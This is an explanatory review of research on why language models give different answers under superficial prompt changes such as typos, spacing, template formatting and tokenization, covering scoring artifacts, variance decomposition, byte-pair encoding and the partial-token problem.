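# Why language models are brittle to superficial input changes: the proposed explanations and their evidence

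## What counts as a superficial change, and how a model turns a prompt into an answer

A language model predicts how a text continues. People give it a text, called the prompt, and read the continuation as an answer. Small changes that leave the question the same, such as a doubled space, a typing error or a reworded instruction, can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Brittleness is the tendency of a model's answers, or its accuracy over many questions, to shift under such changes. Researchers have proposed several causes, each of which acts at a particular point between prompt and answer or at a particular stage of training.

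### From prompt to answer

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), for example, used a prompt with an instruction to select the best completion, the text "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", four choices (A. yellow, B. grey, C. blue, D. pink) and the ending "The correct answer is:". The template is the fixed text and layout around the question, here the instruction, the labels and the line breaks. The question is deliberately trivial. Its answer is in the prompt, so the model only has to find the matching choice and produce its letter.

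A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text of this prompt into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and gives the model each token's number in a fixed vocabulary instead of the letters. Tokens can include spaces. For some of the models in this study, the token for the answer is a space followed by A, which is a different vocabulary entry from A alone. A vocabulary allows many ways of cutting the same text, since smaller tokens can also spell out a word that has its own token, but a tokenizer normally produces only one sequence for a given text, called the canonical tokenization.

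For each token, the model looks up a stored list of numbers and revises it through a series of layers. Olmo 7B, one of the models Wiegreffe and colleagues examined, has 32 layers. The list at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state. In LLaMA-2-7B, a model of similar size from Meta, it holds 4,096 numbers. Within each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. By the last layer, the hidden state at the prompt's final token must contain the information that determines the next token.

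A model seems to choose an option first and work out its letter later. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a hidden state as input, to predict which option a model would pick. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the probes succeeded in the middle layers right after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". The researchers then shuffled the letters but kept the options in order. At the end of the option list, the probes could still predict the chosen option's position but no longer its letter. In late layers close to the answer, they could predict the letter but not the position. A model can therefore get such a question wrong by choosing the wrong option or by attaching the wrong letter to the right one.

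To turn the final hidden state into a prediction, the model rescales it and multiplies it by a large matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every probability positive, and the division makes them add up to one. The ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits: $p_A / p_B = e^{z_A - z_B}$. Suppose A has a logit of 4 and B a logit of 3. A is then about 2.7 times as probable as B. If an edit to the prompt lowers A's logit by only 0.6 and raises B's by the same amount, B becomes more probable than A. The decision margin is the difference between the logits of the most probable answer and the second most probable.

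Wiegreffe and colleagues take the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. In ordinary use, the software picks a token from the whole vocabulary, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. A reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps first, may generate thousands of tokens before it reaches its answer.

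Random sampling can change a model's answer even when the prompt stays the same, but it doesn't fully explain brittleness. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares repeated samples from one wording with samples from different, equivalent wordings. Answers disagreed more across different wordings in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different.

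Training sets all the numbers in this computation, from the first stored lists to the last matrix. Pretraining adjusts the model to raise the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. It is the exponential of the average of $-\log p$ over the text's tokens, so a lower value means a more predictable text. Pretraining alone produces a base model. Most developers then add instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of instructions and good responses. They often make these pairs from existing datasets. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes the usual recipe, in which a template turns each raw example into a written instruction and an expected response. If each dataset has only one template, the training data presents every question of that kind in the same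 layout.

### Superficial changes, attacks and changes of meaning

A superficial change alters a prompt's wording, layout, spelling or spacing but leaves the task and its correct answer the same. In *perturber*, a catalogue of such edits from IBM Research, Tran (2026) gives examples from a set of school science questions. Asked "Which is a chemical change?", a model correctly chose frying an egg, but when a typing error turned "Which" into "hWahc", it chose crushing a piece of bread. Doubling a few spaces in "Which of these objects is opaque?" changed the answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows.

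*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a superficial change in wording by comparing direct instructions, such as "Answer using exactly eight words", with roundabout ones, such as "Your answer should have no length other than eight words". All five people who judged the two forms read them as the same requirement. Taken together, eleven models complied with the roundabout form 12.2 percentage points less often.

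An answer flip is a change in a model's answer to a question after a superficial change to the prompt. Average scores can understate how common flips are, because flips that correct mistakes offset flips that introduce them. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports that light edits to French questions flipped 3.18% of Qwen3-32B's answers. Of all answers, 1.55% went from right to wrong and 1.37% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.18 percentage points.

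It can be hard to tell whether an edit preserves meaning. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) applies a strict test to factual claims, under which an edit fails if any possible evidence could support one version but not the other. Changing "20% better" to "25% better" fails, as does changing it to "approximately 20% better", which allows more values. Changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" passes as a shift of tone, though some readers would disagree. A looser test is enough for questions with a fixed answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires that the expected answer stay the same and that the edit not remove information the question needs. Even a small edit can fail this test, for instance by breaking up the phrase "greater than". When Tran had another language model judge the catalogue's edits on six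 sample texts, it accepted all the layout edits as preserving meaning, but only 74% of the word edits. Six texts is a small sample, but the result suggests that some flips that studies attribute to typing errors and word swaps may come from prompts whose meaning did change.

Attacks are separate from superficial changes. An attacker looks for an input that makes a model fail or give a response it should withhold, and may hide instructions where a person cannot see them. Tran therefore treats hidden instructions as out of scope. Attackers can also use some superficial changes, such as look-alike letters from another alphabet, which help people forge web addresses. Tran still counts these letters as superficial changes because the text reads the same and contains no added instruction.

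### How large the effect can be

Much of the later work refers back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which measured the effect of formatting. The paper defines a grammar of prompt formats that an ordinary user might plausibly choose without trying to make the model fail. Each format consists of fields, and each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Further rules govern capitalization, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. Equivalent formats keep the same descriptors in the same arrangement and differ only in details such as separators, capitalization, spacing and numbering.

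The researchers tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, each in ten randomly chosen equivalent formats. They kept the worked examples in the prompt the same, so only the formatting varied. They measured the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of worked examples, and the spread reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. It persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning.

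Testing ten formats gives only a lower bound on the spread, and wider searches found larger gaps. With 320 formats per task and one worked example, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5, under a different scoring method, had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. A single punctuation mark could account for most of such a gap. On a task that asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains, LLaMA-2-7B scored 4.3% when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the colons must have steered the model towards wrong labels.

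Those scores come from ranking the permitted answers by probability. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked whether the model's generated text began with the right answer, the format with colons scored higher, at 61.2% against 33.2% without them. No format proved good in general. If one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Accuracy also did not move in a consistent direction as small changes accumulated. Over two successive single changes, it rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as often as it would by chance.

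These results are for models from 2022 and 2023. Newer models remain sensitive, at least to wording. Zhan and colleagues tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that compliance with an exact word count fell from 49.2% with the plainest instruction to 18.7% with "Use no word count except N".

### The proposed causes and the kinds of evidence

The proposed causes act at different stages. During tokenization, the first step, a small edit can replace one common token with several rare ones. Inside the layers, the hidden states of two paraphrases may remain different enough that later layers process them as if they were different questions. At the output, almost any disturbance can reverse the ranking of two answers with nearly equal logits. Other explanations concern training. Pretraining text contains some wordings far more often than others, and a model may handle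 the common ones better. Training can also reward reliance on surface cues, which are features of the input's form, such as word overlap or sentence pattern, that often accompany an answer but do not determine it. Instruction tuning on a few templates may tie what a model learns to those templates. Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a rare wording might cause errors by narrowing the gap between the logits of competing answers.

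Some of the evidence consists of correlations across prompts. Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the last hidden state which of ten formats a prompt had used. With 100 summary numbers to work with, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time on every task. With only two, it did less well, and its accuracy correlated moderately with the spread in the model's accuracy across formats (0.42 with one worked example in the prompt, 0.56 with five). Formats that lie further apart inside the model thus tend to differ more in accuracy, but some third property of a task could produce both the separation and the spread.

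Interventions, in which a researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, come closer to showing causes. Tran intervened on the input of science questions, keeping the answer choices identical byte for byte. Sadrieh intervened on training. When models learned from several phrasings of each instruction at once, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the trained parameters. Training rules that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variation across phrasings in models where all parameters were trained. This does not prove that the conflicts cause the brittleness, since a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

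Researchers can also trace the computation inside the network. Probes like those Wong and colleagues used show that a hidden state contains some information, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether it does. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran a model on a question whose answer was A, and again with the choices rearranged so that the answer was B. They copied the hidden state at the final position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In the instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, copying from layers well before the 24th left the answer at A, while copying from layer 24 changed it to B.

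The same researchers also applied the model's last step, which converts the hidden state to logits, to earlier layers. When the choices were labeled with the unusual letters Q, Z, R and X, the model at first gave high logits to A, B, C and D, and switched to the letters in the prompt only in late layers. Changing the labels can therefore change how the model computes an answer even when the answer is correct. So far, such work has mostly covered small models and short questions.

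Three questions help to tell the explanations apart: which answers flip, what would remove the effect, and how larger models should behave. If tokenization is to blame, the harm should depend on how the tokens change. If the cause is close decisions, flips should occur mainly on questions where the model was already nearly undecided. The remedy might likewise be a different tokenizer, more varied training or something else. The evidence on model size is mixed. Sadrieh cites earlier work in which the variation across prompts grew slightly from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat, even as average performance rose. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, flips under light edits fell from 7.65% of answers in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 3.75% in the 27-billion-parameter one.

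## How much of the measured variation comes from scoring and from particular questions

A benchmark score depends on the scoring method as well as on the model. On Sclar and colleagues' stereotype task, changing only the scoring method reversed which of two formats did better. Some of the reported brittleness may therefore come from the measurement rather than from tokenization or training.

### Variation that the scoring method produces

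Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this idea on seven models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-mini. Three of their six benchmarks are multiple-choice. ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA contain school-level science questions, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level ones. The other three require free-form answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics (MATH) and facts (SimpleQA). They put each question into twelve templates, written with the help of GPT-4o. Some of the multiple-choice templates lettered the options and others numbered them. One required the reply "I have chosen option [choice]".

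The researchers compared two scoring methods. The conventional method took the most probable option as the model's answer to multiple-choice questions and applied fixed text-matching rules on NarrativeQA and MATH. The other gave a second language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the reference answer and the reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the reference.

Conventional scoring can be misleading. If a template asks for a full sentence, the model may give most of its probability to the word "I". The score then depends on the small probabilities left for the option labels. On NarrativeQA, the reply "Fifty years" gets half credit against the reference "50 years" because the rule counts shared words.

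On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point, around a mean of 90%. The models' rankings also varied less across templates. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under both. Each row uses the same models in both columns.

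| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The GPQA figure is still only 0.50. It rises to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues add three commercial models, but models are also easier to rank when their abilities differ more. On MATH, the judge made almost no difference because the conventional scorer already simplified expressions and recognized equivalent ones. Fixed rules can therefore work well if they accept the different forms a right answer can take.

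A single unsuitable template can account for most of the uncertainty in a score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much each part of an evaluation adds to the uncertainty of the final score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates, and the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty. Messing excluded a fifth template, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter and produced many replies that were cut off. Including it and marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%.

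Likelihood scoring can also understate the variation. Sadrieh found a smaller gap between the best and worst templates when ranking the permitted answers by likelihood than when comparing the generated text with the reference. Ranking only requires the right option to remain slightly more likely than the others, whereas generated text can change in many more ways. Sadrieh had also fine-tuned the models on tasks with mostly short answers, which may have made the likelihoods more reliable than in Hua and colleagues' tests.

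### What a lenient judge could hide

Hua and colleagues told the judge to ignore explanations and consider only the final answer, so a reply in the wrong format can count as correct. That is reasonable for measuring knowledge, but it can hide the practical effect of a template change, since a program that expects a single letter may fail when it receives a full sentence. A lenient judge could also accept a vague reply or one that names two options. Scoring answers only as right or wrong misses answer flips from one wrong answer to another.

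To check the judge, three students graded the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, using one model per benchmark. The judge agreed closely with the majority of the students, with a kappa of 0.92 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Kappa was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, but the students also agreed least with one another on that benchmark. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge hardly changed the results on ARC-Challenge. A lenient judge is therefore unlikely to explain the stable multiple-choice scores, but it might explain those for free answers. The choice of judge matters far more when the judge has no reference answer. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and prompt wording by itself for less than 0.5%.

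The students' grades also show that answers can change between right and wrong even when scored carefully. Only 73% of the questions were right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve, so more than a quarter changed at least once. On GPQA, only 52% stayed the same. Hua and colleagues take these numbers as evidence that templates have little effect, which is correct for average accuracy but not for individual questions. Two templates chosen at random would disagree less often, because twelve templates give each question more chances to change.

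### Dividing a score into its parts

Messing uses a statistical model that makes precise how flips can cancel out in an average. Without its terms for different models and sampling settings, it gives the score of question $i$ under template $t$ as

$$Y_{it} = \mu + a_i + b_t + c_{it} + e_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mu$ is the average over all questions and templates. The question effect $a_i$ is high for easy questions and low for hard ones. The template effect $b_t$ is how much a template raises or lowers scores across all questions. The interaction $c_{it}$ is a template's additional effect on a particular question. The noise $e_{it}$ is the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

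Suppose a model answers ten questions under two templates, A and B, with no random noise:

| Questions | Score under A | Score under B | Question effect | Interaction under A | Interaction under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 1 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5–6 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7–8 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 9–10 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy is 60% under both templates, so the template effect is zero, but the model gets four of the ten questions right under one template and wrong under the other. Comparing accuracy alone would miss these changes. The variance of the twenty scores is 0.24, of which 0.14 comes from the questions and 0.10 from the interaction between question and template.

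Larger benchmarks hide the interaction even better. If $N$ questions each run once under $T$ templates, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}{NT}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one kind of effect. The interaction's variance is divided by both numbers, so it soon becomes negligible. Messing's 2.7% is a share of this kind of variance, and says little about how often single answers flip.

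A study that runs each combination once cannot separate interaction from noise. Romanou and colleagues found that about half of the variance in whether answers were correct arose within questions for most open-weight models, and more than a quarter for commercial ones, but these figures combine template effects, interaction and noise. The amount of noise is hard to estimate. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which repeats whole evaluations, differences between the repeats explained at most 1.2% of the variance, but about a quarter remained unexplained, and that remainder would include any random changes in single answers.

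### How much depends on the particular question

Sadrieh estimated the interaction from the gaps between best and worst templates. For each question, the local gap is its score under the template that suits it best minus its score under the one that suits it worst. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst templates' average scores. The interaction fraction compares them:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{global gap}}{\text{average local gap}}$$

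In the table above, the global gap is 0 and the average local gap is 0.4, so the fraction is 1. If the model had answered all four disputed questions correctly under template A, its accuracy would have been 80% under A and 40% under B. Both gaps would then be 0.4, and the fraction would be 0.

Sadrieh applied this to four fine-tuned models on eleven test sets not used in their training, with five to fifteen templates each. The fraction averaged 54%. It exceeded 70% on ANLI, where the model decides whether one text follows from another, and on WiC, where it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion task, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question. The 54% can't be compared with Romanou and colleagues' figure because it is a ratio of gaps, not a share of variance. It also depends on the number of templates, since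 each added template gives every question another chance of an extreme score.

The fraction was somewhat lower in the larger models, falling from 57% to 53% for Llama and from 66% to 41% for Qwen. Sadrieh advises caution about the larger Qwen model because its training left out the output layer.

Scoring does not seem to cause these flips. Sadrieh read a small Llama model's answers to the six most variable questions from COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options per question. The model always wrote one of the two options, but its choices split roughly evenly between them across the templates, and no template was clearly best or worst. Because these six questions were extreme cases, they show that the model's answer can change with the template, but not how often this happens.

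Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for finding such questions in classification tasks. They reword the task description 30 times and record the share of rewordings, $p(y \mid x)$, under which the model puts input $x$ in class $y$. With $C$ classes, the sensitivity of the model on that input is

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C} \sum_y p(y \mid x) \ln p(y \mid x)$$

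It is 0 if the model always chooses the same class and 1 if its choices spread evenly over all of them. Nobody needs to know the right answer to compute it. Consistency does require the right answers, because it compares two inputs that belong to the same class:

$$K(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \left| p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x') \right|$$

Sensitivity and consistency were almost uncorrelated (−0.03) once Errica and colleagues set aside cases with very low sensitivity. The researchers suggest that high sensitivity with high consistency points to a fault in the prompt, since rewordings cause similar mistakes throughout a class, while low consistency points to the model. But consistency only compares how often the model chose each class, without accounting for which rewording led to each choice. If questions 5 and 7 in the table belonged to the same class and the model had two classes to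 choose from, each question would get each class half the time. Their consistency would be a perfect 1, even though the template that helps one harms the other.

Some interaction between wording and question may come from gaps in the task description that affect only certain questions. Errica and colleagues used sensitivity to find one such gap in a prompt that had Llama-3-70B sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for. The ten questions on which the model was most sensitive all asked for dates, as in "When was the telephone invented?", and the prompt didn't make clear which class dates belong to. Across 30 rewordings each, the model chose the right class, "Number", 152 times out of 300. After they added a sentence saying that dates count as numbers, the total rose to 259.

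### Why templates can dominate the logits

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, report the seemingly opposite result that templates matter more than questions. They put 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets into twelve templates and recorded the logit of the correct option at the end of each prompt. They then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in this logit between template and question. The template's share was much larger than the question's in nine of the eleven models tested, which had up to 4 billion parameters. The two exceptions were GPT-2 models.

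However, a model's answer depends on how the options' logits compare, so a template that raises them all equally doesn't change the answer. Suppose the right option has a logit of 12 under one template and 7 under another on one question, and 11 and 6 on a second question. The template then explains 96% of the variance in these logits. But if the highest-scoring wrong option is always exactly one point lower, the decision margin never changes and no answer flips.

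Liu and Chu's templates could well have such a common effect. Some end with "Answer:", after which a letter is the natural continuation, while others stop after the last option, where a model might continue with something else. An appendix partly supports this explanation. Between templates, the log probabilities of a correct option and a randomly chosen wrong one changed by similar amounts, while that of a random digit changed much less. But these figures give only the size of each change, not its direction. They would be the same if the correct option's log probability rose and the wrong one's fell by the same amount, which might change the model's answer. Repeating the analysis of variance on the decision margin would settle the matter.

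The two results are compatible because Sadrieh measured how the scores of individual answers changed, while Liu and Chu measured the level of one logit. Liu and Chu's regression also has no separate term for the interaction, so the interaction is part of the unexplained variation.

### What is left for a cause to explain

Better scoring removes many of the largest swings in accuracy. The remaining flips are mostly concentrated in particular questions, apart from cases like HellaSwag, where some templates do badly on almost all questions. A template can act the same way on every question and still flip the answers to only some of them, so this pattern does not establish Sadrieh's conclusion that a remedy must act on individual examples.

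Suppose a template adds 1 to the logit of option A on every question. Where A trailed B by 0.5, the model now switches from B to A, which makes its answer right if A is correct and wrong if B is correct. If these two cases are equally common, accuracy stays the same, and the analysis of scores attributes every flip to the interaction between template and question. Yet the cause is a constant preference for A, and correcting it would remove the flips. A proposed cause can therefore be general, as long as it accounts for which questions flip and in which direction.

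## How a small edit changes the tokens a model receives

A model receives only token numbers, so the tokenizer is the first place where a small edit to the text can become a large change in the model's input. Two texts that differ by one keystroke can share few tokens.

### How byte-pair encoding divides text

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a data compression method from 1994. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers build such a tokenizer. They take a large sample of text and usually split it at the spaces, so that no token can span two words. A program then breaks each chunk into bytes, the units in which computers store text (one for an English letter, usually three for a Chinese character). It finds the most frequent pair of neighboring bytes or tokens, joins that pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and adds the new token to the vocabulary.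 It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, such as 130,000 tokens for Llama 3 or 200,000 for GPT-4o.

To divide a new text, the tokenizer starts from bytes again and applies these merges in the order in which it learned them. Suppose a toy tokenizer has learned only three merges, where ␣ stands for a space:

1. h + e → he
2. t + he → the
3. ␣ + the → ␣the

| Text | Merges that apply | Tokens |
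|---|---|---|
| the | 1, 2 | the |
| ␣the | 1, 2, 3 | ␣the |
| The | 1 | T, he |
| teh | none | t, e, h |

The four texts have no token in common. A real tokenizer has many more merges and normally includes "The" as a token. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tokenizer may even include "teh" if its builders used web text in which that typo is frequent.

Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, give an example from GPT-4's tokenizer, which divides "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". A capital S changes the first token to "Str", and an opening parenthesis changes it to "(str". The word with a space before it, as in the middle of a sentence, shares no token with the version at the start of a line. Sixteen variants of the word involve more than twenty different tokens. The numbers that identify these tokens contain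 no information about spelling, so a model has to learn from its training text that all the variants are the same word. It has plenty of opportunity to learn this for common words, but much less for the fragments that a typing error leaves behind.

### How far a wrong letter spreads

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much an edit changes the token sequence. Their measure, token-edit distance, is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the original sequence into the new one, divided by the original length. In the toy tokenizer, typing "teh" for "the" takes three such steps, because "the" is one token and "teh" is three. Leaving out the word takes only one step.

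The researchers corrupted text either by replacing characters with random ones or by deleting words. At a rate of 10%, replacing characters produced a token-edit distance of 0.66 to 0.71 with the tokenizers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama, while deleting words produced a distance of 0.11.

Much of this gap comes from how the noise rates are chosen. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one error, so character noise damages about four times as many words as word noise at the same rate. The difference is smaller for a single edit. One wrong character changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, and one missing word changes 1.0 to 1.7.

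Tao and colleagues then tested 18 language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 1,000 sentences. They compared each model's next-token probabilities after the clean text, $p$, with those after the noisy text, $q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

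The measured difference between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no token in common. In the models that the researchers later trained further, it averaged 0.30 with 10% character noise and 0.17 with 10% word deletion. Character noise thus changed the tokens about six times as much as word deletion did, but changed the predictions less than twice as much.

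The paper's main result is that, as noise increased, the 18 models' predictions drifted from the originals at more similar rates under word deletion than under character noise. The variation between models (the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over noise levels) was 2.0% for word deletion and 4.8% for character noise. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization, since each tokenizer splits a damaged word differently.

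Their best evidence comes from sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers. Under character noise, the variation between models was 14.2% across nine of them, but only 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups that shared a tokenizer. Models that share a tokenizer also tend to share an architecture, so this comparison can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. The researchers also kept the share of corrupted characters fixed while grouping them into longer runs. Runs of twelve characters disturbed the tokens about half as much as scattered single characters did (0.36 against 0.73), and the variation between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. But longer runs also leave more words undamaged, so this test can't isolate the tokenizer's effect either.

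For the language models, the tokenizer can't be the whole explanation. The seven Qwen2.5 models in the study share a tokenizer, yet their divergences under 10% character noise ranged from 0.27 to 0.36, most of the range for all 18 models (0.24 to 0.36). Among the instruction-tuned versions, divergence mostly rose with size. A larger divergence doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers, since probabilities can shift a lot without changing which token is most probable.

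Tao and colleagues state that token distance is only part of the cause. When a word edit and a character edit disturb the tokens equally, the word edit changes a model's internal representation about three times as much, presumably because removing a word removes its meaning, while a misspelled word often remains recognizable. Training also matters, since further training on text with character noise lowered the average divergence from 0.30 to 0.17 with the tokenizer unchanged. Training on text with missing words lowered it just as much, so the models can't have improved only by learning particular misspellings.

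Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, ran a similar comparison on GPT-2, but replaced words instead of deleting them. They measured how much the model's generated text changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random errors in 5% of characters changed it by 0.54, and errors from neighboring keys by 0.51. Replacing 5% of words changed it by only 0.21 when the new words were random and 0.13 when they were synonyms. These rates are not directly comparable, because errors in 5% of characters damage about 23% of five-letter words. Replacing 30% of words with random ones changed the output by 0.57, so a misspelled word seems to have disturbed GPT-2 about as much as a wrong one. That is a large effect for an error a reader might not notice, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and newer models may respond differently.

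### Prompts that end inside a token

An edit at the very end of a prompt can do harm in a different way, which doesn't depend on unfamiliar fragments. The tokenizer processes the prompt before the model writes anything, so the last token has to stop where the prompt stops. Sometimes the tokenizer would have used one longer token for the end of the prompt and the start of the continuation together. In symbols,

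$$\text{encode}(\text{prompt}) + \text{encode}(\text{continuation}) \neq \text{encode}(\text{prompt} + \text{continuation})$$

When a prompt ends partway through a token, the model can give the obvious continuation a very low probability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial token problem. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, illustrate it with the prompt "Hello wor", which OLMo2-1B receives as "Hello" and "␣wor". The model gives the obvious continuation, "ld", a probability of only 0.0005, because "␣world" was always a single token in its training text, so "␣wor" never came before "ld". After "Hello" alone, the model gives "␣world" a probability of 0.03, about 60 times higher.

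In English, this most often happens when a prompt ends with a space. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, so a model can continue "The capital of France is" with the single token "␣Paris". If the prompt ends with a space, that space becomes its own token and the model has to continue with "Paris". Training text hardly ever contains this sequence, because the tokenizer would have joined the space to the word. A separate space token mostly comes before text that doesn't merge with it, such as digits in some tokenizers.

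*Mind the Gap* (2025) measures how tokenizing the space before an answer letter affects scores on multiple-choice tests. Some researchers end the prompt with "Answer:" and a space, then score the bare letters. Others leave out the space and score tokens that contain both the space and the letter. All 15 models scored higher on MMLU when the space and letter formed one token, with gains of 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. This moved Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points.

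The same study also tested numbers in place of the letters, which serves as a control. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% either way, because its tokenizer always separates a space from a digit, which made the two prompts identical. The effect disappears when the token boundary stays the same. It is modest on MMLU, possibly because the scoring compares only the four labels and so ignores any loss of probability that they share.

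Xu and colleagues looked for natural prompts that end with a complete word but partway through a token. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In German, which joins words into compounds, the figure ranged from 3% to 38%. In code, where tokenizers merge runs of punctuation such as "():", more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for every tokenizer except Gemma's.

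They then gave models the trivial task of repeating a sentence or a piece of code, with the start of the repetition already supplied. Half of the prompts stopped at one of these boundaries, and the other half stopped slightly earlier, where a token would normally end. Accuracy was 61 to 96 percentage points lower when the prompt stopped inside a token. In Chinese, the correct next token was on average about three orders of magnitude less probable. Larger models did no better than smaller ones and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned the tokenizer's usual sequences more thoroughly, and so assign the unusual sequence a lower probability.

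These figures cover only prompts that end partway through a token. Some of the errors counted were mild, such as an extra space or a different expression with the same meaning.

This problem does not arise in most English conversation, because an English prompt that ends with a complete word and no space also ends at a token boundary, and chat software inserts special tokens between the user's message and the reply. That could change if developers adopt tokens that contain several words. If "by the way" were a single token, a prompt that ends in "by the" would end partway through that token. Liu and colleagues built a tokenizer with multiword tokens, which used up to 33% fewer tokens for the same text and raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks by 4 points.

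### Repairs at the end of the prompt

Software can correct the problem without retraining the model. Token healing removes the last token of the prompt and has the model choose again, allowing only continuations that match the removed text. For "Hello wor", it removes "␣wor" and permits "␣world". Removing exactly one token does not always work. ByteSampler, by Hayase and colleagues, instead considers all the token sequences that the tokenizer could produce for a text beginning with the prompt. It computes the probability the model assigns to each, samples one according to these probabilities, and lets the model continue from there. The number of sequences stays small because only the last few tokens of the prompt can vary.

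Xu and colleagues tried both on the repetition task with Qwen3-32B:

| Accuracy (%) | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stops inside a token | 15.4 | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| Prompt stops at an earlier token boundary | 93.9 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
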